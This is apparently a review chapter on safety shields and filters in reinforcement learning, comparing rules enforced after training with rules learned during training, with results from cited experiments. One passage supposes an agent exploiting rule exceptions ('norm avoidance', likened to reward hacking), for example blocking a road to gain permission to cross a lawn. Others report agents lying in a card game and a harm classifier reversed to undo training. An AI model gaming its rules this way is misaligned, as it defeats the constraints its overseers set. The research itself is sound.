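If the robot can't replan, it never delivers the parcel. Ranking its actions, as Alshiekh and colleagues suggest, doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the robot has learned the correct value of every move with the lawn open. At the edge, its best move is to cross, worth 8. The shield blocks that, so the robot takes its second choice and steps back, which it values at 6. One step from the edge, it values going forward at 7 and returning to the depot at 5, so it goes forward again. It walks back and forth between these two squares, losing a point for every step, until somebody fetches it.

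However, each of those values assumes the robot can cross the lawn later. A second choice is useful only if its value doesn't depend on breaking the rule at the next step. The robot has to record that the lawn is closed and recalculate the values, which a fixed policy can't do.

### Pac-Man and the forbidden ghosts

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, measured how much worse an agent does when a rule is enforced only after training, using a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 500 points for winning, which requires eating all the food on a board of 15 squares, and loses if the single ghost catches it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghost harmless for a while, during which the player can eat the ghost for an extra 200 points.

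The rule indirectly forbade eating ghosts. It required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and under further statements, eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, which was not benevolent. At each move, a supervisor used a theorem prover to find the actions that broke the rule and removed them from the agent's options. If every action broke the rule, the supervisor allowed those that broke it least.

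Neufeld trained an ordinary agent only to score points. A second, norm-trained agent also received a penalty whenever the supervisor classified its action as forbidden. This agent learned the penalty value separately from the game value, then either added the two with a suitable weight or gave the penalty strict priority. Both methods produced the same policy. Each agent trained for 9,000 games, then played 1,000 test games with the supervisor and 1,000 without it.

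| Agent | Supervisor in test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-trained | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Norm-trained | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts, but the agent then lost more than half its games and nearly all of its average score. Nearly all of this loss came from adding the rule late, not from the rule itself, because the norm-trained agent with the supervisor followed the rule almost perfectly and scored slightly more than the ordinary agent did with no rule. The ordinary agent had presumably learned to approach the ghost after eating the power pellet, which is dangerous when it can no longer eat ghosts.

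The norm-trained agent did well without the supervisor, but it still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor it ate one, by accident, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet. Training gave the agent a good plan within the rule, and the supervisor caught most of its remaining mistakes.

The experiment is small, and a second one in the same paper had a very different result. In a larger maze with two ghosts, adding the supervisor to an ordinary agent left its win rate almost unchanged, at 91.1% compared with 90.8%. Its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,216, but this time the rule itself accounts for the loss, because the unsupervised agent had eaten about 1.67 ghosts per game, which would be worth 334 points at 200 points each. The norm-trained agent with the supervisor scored 1,204, so adding the rule late did not measurably lower the score.

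Neufeld doesn't explain the difference. It may be that a larger maze gives a blocked agent more ways round a ghost, but the agents in the two experiments also learned by different methods. Either way, the collapse on the small board isn't a general estimate of how much late enforcement reduces performance.

In the larger maze, the supervised ordinary agent still ate about 43 ghosts per 1,000 games, compared with 34 for the norm-trained agent without a supervisor. Neufeld thinks this probably happened because the ordinary agent sometimes got trapped between two harmless ghosts and had to eat one. The supervisor checks only the current action, so it doesn't prevent a series of permitted moves from leading into a trap. A shield built by working backwards from violations could block the move that enters the trap, but it needs a model of how ghosts move, whereas the supervisor needs only a description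 of the current state.

Training an agent to follow the rule can also fail. When Neufeld gave the rule strict priority in the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed in its starting square, where it could never eat a ghost.

### Suppressing lies in a card game

A rule can be easy to add after training if the agent has already learned the value of its other options. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) studies agents that play Coup, a card game in which players hold hidden cards and claim the powers those cards give. A player may claim a card it doesn't have, but loses a card if an opponent challenges the lie.

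Most agents that learn values keep a single number for each action. These agents learned four, one each for winning, lying successfully, challenging successfully and provoking a mistaken challenge. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

value of action = m₁ × winning + m₂ × lying + m₃ × challenging + m₄ × provoking

During training, the weight on winning was 1 and the others were 0. The agent therefore chose actions only to win, but it still learned to predict the other three values. After training, the researchers could discourage lying by making m₂ negative.

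Suppose a lie has a winning value of 4.0 and a lying value of 0.8, while an honest move has values of 3.9 and 0.1. With m₂ = 0, the agent lies because 4.0 is more than 3.9. With m₂ = −1, the lie is worth 3.2 and the honest move 3.8, so the agent is honest and gives up only 0.1 of winning value. If the lie's winning value were 6.0, the agent would still lie, because a negative weight penalizes lying after training but doesn't forbid it.

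Keane and colleagues tried weights from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each. Negative weights reduced lying to almost zero, with very little effect on how often the agent won. Positive weights increased lying. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often.

The researchers suggest that lying helps in only a few situations in Coup, so an honest agent has to change only a few of its moves. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the game. Coup offers an honest alternative on every turn, often nearly as good as the lie, whereas the delivery robot has to retrace its steps to reach one. The method also requires designers to identify the behaviour before training, so that the agent can learn a separate value for it. It works only for agents that choose actions by comparing learned values, which rules out agents trained by many modern methods.

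### Steering agents in text adventures

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried a similar idea without needing the agent to learn separate values. They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures with labels for harmful choices such as deception and killing, and tested agents on ten of the games. Each agent had learned a value for every available choice by playing for points. The researchers then trained classifiers on other games to predict whether a choice was harmful, and mixed the two sources:

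π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent is the probability of each choice based on the agent's learned values, and P_classifier is higher for choices that look harmless. α sets the classifier's influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. The violation scores below are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. The agent with an "artificial conscience" received a penalty for harmful choices during training.

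| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 | 142 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.65 | 106 | 98 |
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the rule after training reduced harm but also lowered the agent's score. At α = 0.5, the agent lost nearly half its points. At α = 1, it scored no more than an agent choosing at random, because the classifier doesn't take points into account. The agent trained with a conscience reduced violations by a similar amount overall and kept 93% of the points.

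Mujtaba and colleagues rightly emphasise that their method reduced violations further than the conscience did, and for particular kinds of harm the advantage is large. Steering against deception at α = 0.5 reduced it to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. A developer who cares about one kind of harm and can't retrain might accept the loss of points. But training did much better at reducing harm in general while still letting the agent play well.

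The formula may explain why performance fell so much more than in Coup. Drawing an action from a mixture with α = 0.5 is the same as tossing a coin before each choice and using only the classifier to choose the action if it lands heads. The classifier therefore determines about half of all choices, including those where nothing harmful is at stake. In Coup, the negative weight changes a decision only if an alternative is close enough in value. The agents in both studies had learned values for their alternatives, but only the Coup method compared the benefit of the undesirable action with its penalty for each choice.

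### Changing the rule again

Operators can change an enforced rule without retraining the agent. In a test by Muraccioli and colleagues, for example, a filter enforced joint speed limits on a humanoid robot that had been trained without them. Computing a new shield can also be quick. Alshiekh and colleagues computed one in two seconds for a robot on a grid of 81 squares, though realistic environments can take far longer.

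But when a developer tightens an enforced rule after training, even an agent that trained with the old version faces restrictions it didn't train with. A robot that has learned to avoid one lawn may still plan to cross another lawn that closes later. If the rules change every month, the developer has to retrain the robot regularly or accept that some of its trips will be blocked.

When a rule is relaxed, though, an agent that never learned it can go straight back to its old plan. If the lawn reopens, a robot held back only by a shield returns to the 4-step route and earns 6, while a robot that learned to take the road keeps earning 2 until it retrains.

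Neufeld tested this by giving Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The supervised ordinary agent followed the new rule without retraining. It ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game, about as many as with no rule, and no orange ones. The norm-trained agent continued to avoid both colours, even after training under the new rule, because its inputs gave the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. To fix this, Neufeld had to add colour to the inputs and train a new agent. That agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and won 94.4% of its games, compared with 89.1% for the supervised agent.

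The opposite approach is to train the agent on a more flexible rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a system in which artificial advisers represent different interests, such as the law and the manufacturer, and argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation. Their verdict becomes part of the agent's reward. The agent can then learn to account for a norm and its exceptions when planning, whereas Alcaraz warns that an earlier system, which only selected permitted actions in advance, could be short-sighted. However, the policy changes only through training, so if the advisers' verdict on a norm changes after training ends, the agent will continue to behave as it did before.

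Training on exceptions also gives the agent a reason to exploit them. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking. Suppose the delivery robot may cross the lawn whenever the road is blocked. If it trains under that rule, it may learn to block the road with a parcel. If the rule is added only after training, the robot has had no chance to learn this trick, although it might still discover it if it can replan.

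Finally, a control that is easy to adjust is also easy to misuse. Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers for the agents trained with an artificial conscience, so that the classifiers favoured harmful choices. Violations involving deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of agents that never had a conscience. The researchers present this as a way to correct training that instilled the wrong values, but anyone who controls the setting can also use it to undo good training.

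## Training with the filter that will be used at deployment

A developer who knows the rule before training starts can keep the filter on from the first step onwards. The delivery robot then trains in the same system it will later run in. It learns that if it heads towards the lawn it will only have to walk back, so it starts on the road and avoids the 4 points it lost when the filter was added late.

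A filter can also make the task easier to learn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid while a patrolling adversary tried to catch them. The agent with a shield quickly learned to reach the goal, while the agent without one never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. In a second grid, with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

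These shields listed the safe actions in advance, so the agent always carried out the action it chose. If a filter overwrites the agent's choice instead, the training program has to account for both the action the agent chose and the action that was carried out. Pranger and Könighofer warn that this can bias what the agent learns.

### Which action gets the credit

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record a step on which the filter intervened. The program can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both of the last two as separate records. The reward and the next state always come from what happened when the executed action was taken.

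Suppose the robot is at the fork between the lawn and the road, and the filter replaces any move onto the lawn with a move along the road. The robot proposes the lawn, travels by road and gets a reward of 2. If the program records the proposed move, its estimate for the lawn moves towards 2. That estimate correctly predicts the result of proposing the lawn, though not of crossing it, which is enough while the filter stays on.

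If the program records the executed action instead, the road's estimate moves towards 2, but the lawn's stays at its starting value, say 5, however long training lasts, as it would under a mask. This does no harm as long as the program uses only the estimates for permitted actions. But Q-learning calculates a state's value from the best estimate in the next state, and normally includes the estimates for forbidden actions. One step before the fork, it calculates −1 + 5 = 4, when the robot can really get only −1 + 2 = 1. If a back street from that square is worth 3, the robot will pass it up.

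Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore restrict this calculation to safe actions. They also advise having a Q-learning agent choose the safe action with the highest value, rather than choosing from all actions and then moving to the nearest safe one, because the nearest safe action need not be the best. If the robot's highest-valued action is to drive straight over the grass, the nearest permitted heading might be 30° to the left, into a dead end, while the road lies 45° to the right.

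Many algorithms adjust the policy's probabilities instead of comparing values. For these, Gros and colleagues prove that the correct update uses both actions:

average of ∇ log π(proposed action | s) × A(s, executed action)

The first factor is the direction that makes the proposal more likely. The second, the *advantage*, is how much better the executed action does than the policy's average.

For example, suppose the robot proposes the lawn 80% of the time, the road 10% and a canal path 10%. The canal path returns 3, the road returns 2, and the filter turns the lawn into the road, so the average return is 2.1. Proposing the lawn returns 0.1 less than average, so the correct update makes it less likely. If the program puts the executed action in both places, it attributes the lawn proposals' low returns to the road. On average, the road's logit then falls nine times as fast as it should,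 and the lawn's logit doesn't change.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It even beat the average of the agents trained with no filter. Recording the executed action helped when the filter substituted the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random one.

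A penalty for triggering the filter is much easier to set than a penalty for breaking the rule. Without a filter, the robot's penalty had to exceed 4, because crossing the lawn saved four steps. With the filter on, the robot gains nothing by proposing to cross the lawn, so any penalty above 0 makes the road the better proposal.

### Drone flights with and without the filter in training

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested how much this practice helps. A simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave it. The filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and changed a command only if the drone might otherwise be unable to stay within its limits.

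During training, the researchers filtered every action, subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started each flight from a state that the filter could keep safe. They compared the resulting policies with ones trained the ordinary way, with and without a fixed penalty for violations. Every policy then flew with the filter on, so the ordinary policies show what happens when the filter is added only after training.

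The table gives averages over five training runs and 100 starting points. The best possible return is 250. *Chattering* is rapid switching between correction and no correction, as when a policy keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps correcting it. It was measured by how sharply the motor commands changed.

| Training | Return with filter | Chattering | Training steps with a violation |
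|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter raised the return by about 7% over plain training and cut chattering by more than half. It raised the return by only about 2% over training with a well-chosen violation penalty. That gain is small next to the spread of about 14 points between flights, and the policy with the highest return chattered more than the one trained with the penalty. The penalty had already taught the drone roughly where the limits were, so a filter added after training had less to correct.

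The clearest benefit is that violations almost disappeared during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed its limits slightly when it could find no other solution. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than plain training. However, each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in this simulator probably took more computing time. The saving in steps matters most when each step is slow or expensive, as it is on a real drone.

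The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie, using policies trained in a more detailed simulator. The best filter-trained policy scored 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 after plain training and 311.7 after training with a violation penalty of 1. None of the three filter-trained policies beat the penalised policy on both return and smoothness. These results are good evidence against adding a filter to a policy that has never encountered the rule in any form, but weak evidence that the policy has to learn the rule from the filter.

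### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must hold the agent back, since it forbids some of what the agent might learn from. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this need not be so. If the filter is permissive enough, an agent trained and deployed with it can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The theorem has four main assumptions:

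- Every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever.
- The environment's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and the discount factor γ is below 1.
- The filter is *perfect*: it always outputs a safe action, and it never changes an action that was already safe.

A safe action here, as with a shield, is one that is certain to keep the agent in the winning region. The proof compares two ways of calculating the best achievable value V(s). For an agent that may choose only safe actions,

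V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(next state) ]

For an agent that may propose anything to a filter φ,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(next state) ]

In the second formula, E averages over the states that can follow the filtered action. The filtered action φ(s, a) is always safe, and it can be any safe action, because a perfect filter passes each safe proposal unchanged. Both formulas therefore maximize over the same set of safe actions. When γ is below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

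The filtered environment is also a Markov decision process, with the filter as part of how the environment responds to actions. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in such processes will therefore converge here too, provided its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the trained policy's value is within ε of the best achievable in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

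The step about covering all the safe actions fails if the filter is too strict. Suppose the road runs beside the lawn, and a cautious designer makes the filter block every square that touches grass. The 8-step road is legal, but the filter blocks it, leaving only a 9-step back street. The best return falls from 2 to 1, and no amount of training recovers the difference. If the back street took 12 steps, it would return −2, and the robot would do best to refuse the job.

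A filter can be stricter than necessary without hurting performance, as long as it leaves at least one of the best safe routes open. For example, blocking a legal square behind the depot doesn't affect a robot that has no reason to go there. But designers usually build the filter before they know the best route, so they can't easily check in advance whether the filter leaves it open.

The experiments used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium in two tasks. In Goal, the car drove to a target between pillars, and in Circle, it drove fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the current state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop.

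The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training that ended an episode at the first violation. In Goal, the filtered agents matched the ordinary agent's return. In Circle, the agent with the simulating filter did considerably better than the others, probably because it wasted less time hitting the wall.

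Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the results are encouraging but don't test the theorem directly. The violation count also excludes any violations during the training of the filters' own networks, which took 2,000,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. Learning from experience where crashes happen presumably requires some crashes in the simulator.

### Unsafe proposals the learner cannot tell apart

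The theorem guarantees that the filtered environment has a best policy, but a practical algorithm may not find it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studies one obstacle, which it calls *action aliasing*, where a filter that moves actions to the nearest safe one turns many different proposals into the same action.

When the robot is 2 metres from the grass, its filter permits at most 1 metre per second towards the lawn. The filter reduces proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 metres per second to 1, so they all earn the same return. Suppose the best speed at this point is 0.6, because the robot is about to turn. If the policy proposes only speeds between 1.8 and 2.2, the robot always moves at 1, so the policy's data contain no evidence that a slower speed would be better, or that 1.8 is closer to the best speed than 2.2.

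How much this matters depends on where the designers put the filter. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only proposals and their results, or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the filtered action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. For one family of algorithms, which choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, the two designs also produce identical updates.

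They differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always outputs the same action in a given state. TD3 trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of every action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to all speeds above 1, so it would give the policy no direction in which to adjust. Real critics have errors that often create enough of a slope for the policy to keep changing.

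With the filter in the policy, the algorithm multiplies two slopes:

(change in value per change in executed speed) × (change in executed speed per change in proposed speed)

Above the limit, the second slope is exactly 0, however good or bad the critic is, because a small change to a proposal of 2 metres per second doesn't change what the robot does. The slope can't be left out, since Gros and colleagues had shown that doing so biases the update. The robot can still learn about its sideways speed, which the filter doesn't alter, unless it is in a corner where several limits apply at once.

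When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is the correction penalty. A proposal of 2 then loses more than a proposal of 1.5, so the reward again rises as proposals approach the limit. Once the robot proposes speeds near 1, some of its exploratory proposals fall below 1, and it can discover that 0.6 is better.

Markgraf and colleagues tested two remedies for the problems caused by making the filter part of the policy. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss, which moves proposals to the edge of the safe set but not further inside it. The second, a new method, trains a separate *penalty critic* to predict all the corrections that will follow from a proposal, so it can also steer the policy away from actions that lead to corrections later.

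The table gives average returns for TD3 over seven training runs, and values closer to 0 are better. Each remedy's result is for the best of the four penalty weights tried, which makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are.

| Task | Filter in environment | + correction penalty | Filter in policy | + distance loss | + penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
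| Hold a drone in place | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigate round obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Run a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts. With a remedy, it did as well or better, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long because the program had to calculate the filter's slope at every update. For most developers, it is sensible to start with the filter in the environment.

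The correction penalty made TD3 worse on the pendulum and in the building, even at its best weight. In the building, a weight of 1 cut interventions from about 17 a day to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In principle the penalty should not lower the return, since an agent can avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have chosen. But an agent that explores close to a limit will sometimes overshoot and be penalized, so it may learn to stay away from the limit even where the best safe action is at the limit.

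## Removing the filter after training

Developers can have good reasons to train an agent with a filter and then deploy it without one. A filter that keeps a team of robots apart needs every robot's position and proposed action, and it needs more computation as the team grows. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 simulated robots, a third of the time between actions, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. A shield can also be too cautious. In one test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, a shield made a rover turn back to recharge so early that, when time was short, it did worse than a rover that risked running out of fuel.

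A developer who removes the filter is relying on the agent to have learned to follow the rule without it. Several experiments have tested this by switching the filter off, and the results depend heavily on what else the agent's training included.

### Snake with and without its shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates 15 steps ahead to estimate the risk of a collision for each exit from the next crossing.

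The main experiment used deep Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network. Each agent earned 100 points for a win and 10 for an apple, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. The researchers trained one agent with no shield and one with a strict shield, which blocked any exit with a collision risk above 1%. They trained two more with what they call *informed* shields, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. One of these shields was strict, and the other blocked an exit only if the risk was above 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

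| Shield in training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield did best when tested without one. The penalty for blocked actions helped, but with the strict shield it recovered less than half of the lost wins. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Adding the shield only after training therefore did not hurt the agent trained without one, which won 43 more times with the shield than without it.

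The results appear to come from one training run per row, so the gap between 741 and 776 may be luck. The gap of at least 94 wins between the unshielded agent and each of the others is less likely to be luck, especially as a more cautious agent on another map showed a similar pattern. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it afterwards, which agrees with Cao and Borrelli's view that a shield has to stay.

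A simpler learner in the same study gained much more from training with the shield, winning 96 of 100 games compared with 54 after training without it. The shield seems to have been on for both sets of games, although the description isn't entirely clear about the agent trained without it.

If the shield was on for both, adding it only after training made this learner perform much worse, probably because its only input was the distance to the next apple. It could not learn to avoid the other snake, so without a shield in training, the 100 points it lost in each crash could only distort its estimate of how useful it was to approach an apple. Training with the shield prevented those crashes and allowed a more accurate estimate.

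### What a blocked agent never experiences

The reward in Snake already penalized crashing. The unshielded agent crashed, lost 100 points and learned from it. The shielded agent never crashed, so its rewards did not distinguish a dangerous exit from a safe one.

A penalty for blocked actions gives the agent some of this information. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it works less well than a crash because it applies to a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent has more trouble linking the two. The penalty probably also works less well because a shielded agent gets little experience of dangerous situations, and a penalty for entering them doesn't teach it how to get out.

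Suppose the delivery robot trains with a filter and loses a point whenever it proposes to enter the lawn. It learns to take the road at the fork. But it has never been on the grass, so it hasn't learned to turn back. If it slips onto the grass after the filter is removed, it may continue across the lawn.

Gadipudi and colleagues give both explanations for a much worse failure. They used a filter and a standard algorithm called SAC to train teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. When they removed the filter, 98.3% of episodes included a collision. The filter had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action (the aliasing problem that Markgraf and colleagues describe), so SAC could overestimate the value of unsafe actions. The filter had also kept near-collisions out of the training data.

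### Fading the filter out

If the agent has to experience some violations, the developer can expose it to them gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tested this in six small grid worlds where the agent could observe only part of its situation. In one, it had to reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot that was often out of sight.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, some with no shield and some with one throughout. Others had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

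| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The original caption labels these figures as violations per episode, but it also says an agent can commit at most one per episode. They are almost certainly totals over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds. If so, the finished agents broke the rule in about 20% of episodes when they had never had a shield, 10% when the shield was removed suddenly and 0.1% when it was removed gradually.

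The difference during learning is just as large. Sudden removal led to 1,867 violations, nearly all of which must have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the shield was gone. The researchers implemented the shield as an action mask, and training under a mask does little to make the masked actions less likely. Sudden removal makes all those actions available at once, while gradual removal leads the agent to try a few at a time, so training can make them less likely before the shield is completely gone.

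These agents kept learning from their mistakes for 4,000 episodes after the shield was removed, so the figure of 502 doesn't measure only what they had learned from the shield. An agent whose training stopped when its shield was removed would probably have done worse.

Fading also depends on the violation being bad for the agent. Suppose the filter turns a move onto the lawn into a move along the road with probability p, and crossing the lawn costs a penalty of λ. The average return from proposing the lawn is

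2p + (6 − λ)(1 − p)

With λ = 5 this equals 1 + p, which is less than the road's return of 2 once p falls below 1, so the robot has a reason to prefer the road as soon as the filter starts to fade. With no penalty the average is 6 − 4p, which is more than 2 once p falls below 1, so the robot learns to cross the lawn as soon as the filter lets it. The researchers didn't face this problem in the grid worlds, because violations such as hitting a trap or being caught already greatly reduced the agent's return.

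### A filter, a penalty and a fading filter on a wheeled robot

*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) compared fading with two alternatives. A simulated robot had to reach a small goal in an arena 1.5 metres wide without hitting an obstacle. It drove forward at a fixed speed, and the policy controlled only its turning. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. The episode continued after a collision, so a robot that stayed in the obstacle kept losing points.

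The researchers trained four kinds of agent, with ten runs of each:

- The plain agent had only these rewards.
- The filter agent had a barrier filter that took over near the obstacle.
- The penalty agent had no filter in control, but lost points near the obstacle if its action differed from the one the filter would have chosen.
- The fading agent's action near the obstacle was a weighted average of its own choice and the filter's, and the filter's weight shrank to zero over training.

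The plain agent and the penalty agent learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The filter agent reached the goal reliably while the filter was on, but drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. Only the fading agent both reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without a filter, and by the end of training it earned close to the maximum reward.

The agents' value estimates help explain the difference. At the end of training, the filter agent still gave high values to positions inside the obstacle if the goal lay beyond it. The fading agent had almost the same estimates after a fifth of its training, but by the end it gave the obstacle negative values. It had learned the way to the goal while the filter protected it, and had learned about the obstacle as the protection weakened. If it collided, it could also leave the obstacle and continue to the goal, which the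 filter agent had never needed to practise.

The researchers then ran one policy of each kind on a real four-wheeled robot from ten starting points. The routes closely matched the simulated ones. The paper presents these results in graphs and gives no success rates, so it shows which methods worked but not how often the fading agent still failed.

### Penalising the filter's corrections

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, had much more success with a penalty. Their method uses a barrier filter during training and also penalises the policy for needing it. The penalty has two parts:

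r_cbf = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered velocity, and h, ∇h and α mean the same as in the filter. The constant σ sets how quickly the second part grows as v moves away from v_safe. Both parts are 0 when v is already safe.

Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from the grass, with α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so its filter permits at most 1 metre per second towards the lawn. If the robot proposes 2 metres per second, the first part is −2 + 1 = −1 and the second is about −0.98, for a total of −1.98. If it proposes 1.2 metres per second, the total is about −0.35. As with other correction penalties, the penalty is smaller when the proposal is closer to the limit.

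The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a space with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs in which the robot reached the goal safely.

| Training | Success with a run-time filter | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or filter-based penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
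| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter removed, a robot trained with the filter alone did worse than one with no safety training. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the results with both (92.7%) and with the penalty alone (91.9%) are too close to tell apart with 1,000 runs each. The gap was wider when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, at 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

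Even the best of these policies was much safer with its filter. If a developer removed the filter after training with both, the share of failed runs would rise from 1% to 7.3%. A 7.3% failure rate might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a cushioned wall, but not for one that works among people.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran it without a run-time filter, partly because noisy sensor readings make such filters hard to use on real hardware. In one test, the operator's commands would have driven the robot into obstacles, but it changed its speed and direction to avoid them. In another, it climbed up and down stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, the robot caught its foot on a step and stumbled.

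These demonstrations are weaker evidence about internalisation than the simulations. The researchers don't give success rates, and they didn't train a humanoid with only the filter or only the penalty for comparison. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on the force of the swinging foot, so the barrier terms may not fully explain the result.

### Why the penalty worked in one study and failed in the other

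The penalty agent in the experiments by Guerrier and colleagues failed without a filter, but Yang and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty and no filter, and it succeeded in 91.9% of runs. The tasks in the two studies differed, and those differences probably matter more than the missing filter.

The most important difference is probably when the agents were rewarded. Yang and colleagues rewarded their robot for every step that brought it closer to the goal. The wheeled robot received no reward until it reached a goal with a radius of 5 centimetres, so an untrained policy had little to guide it.

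The wheeled robot also faced large penalties for mistakes. It moved 2 centimetres per step and the obstacle was 40 centimetres across, so driving straight over the middle took at least 20 steps. At 10 points per step, the robot would lose at least 200 points, 20 times the reward for reaching the goal. The plain agent failed under these conditions even without a filter-based penalty, and deducting more points near the obstacle did not help the robot find the goal.

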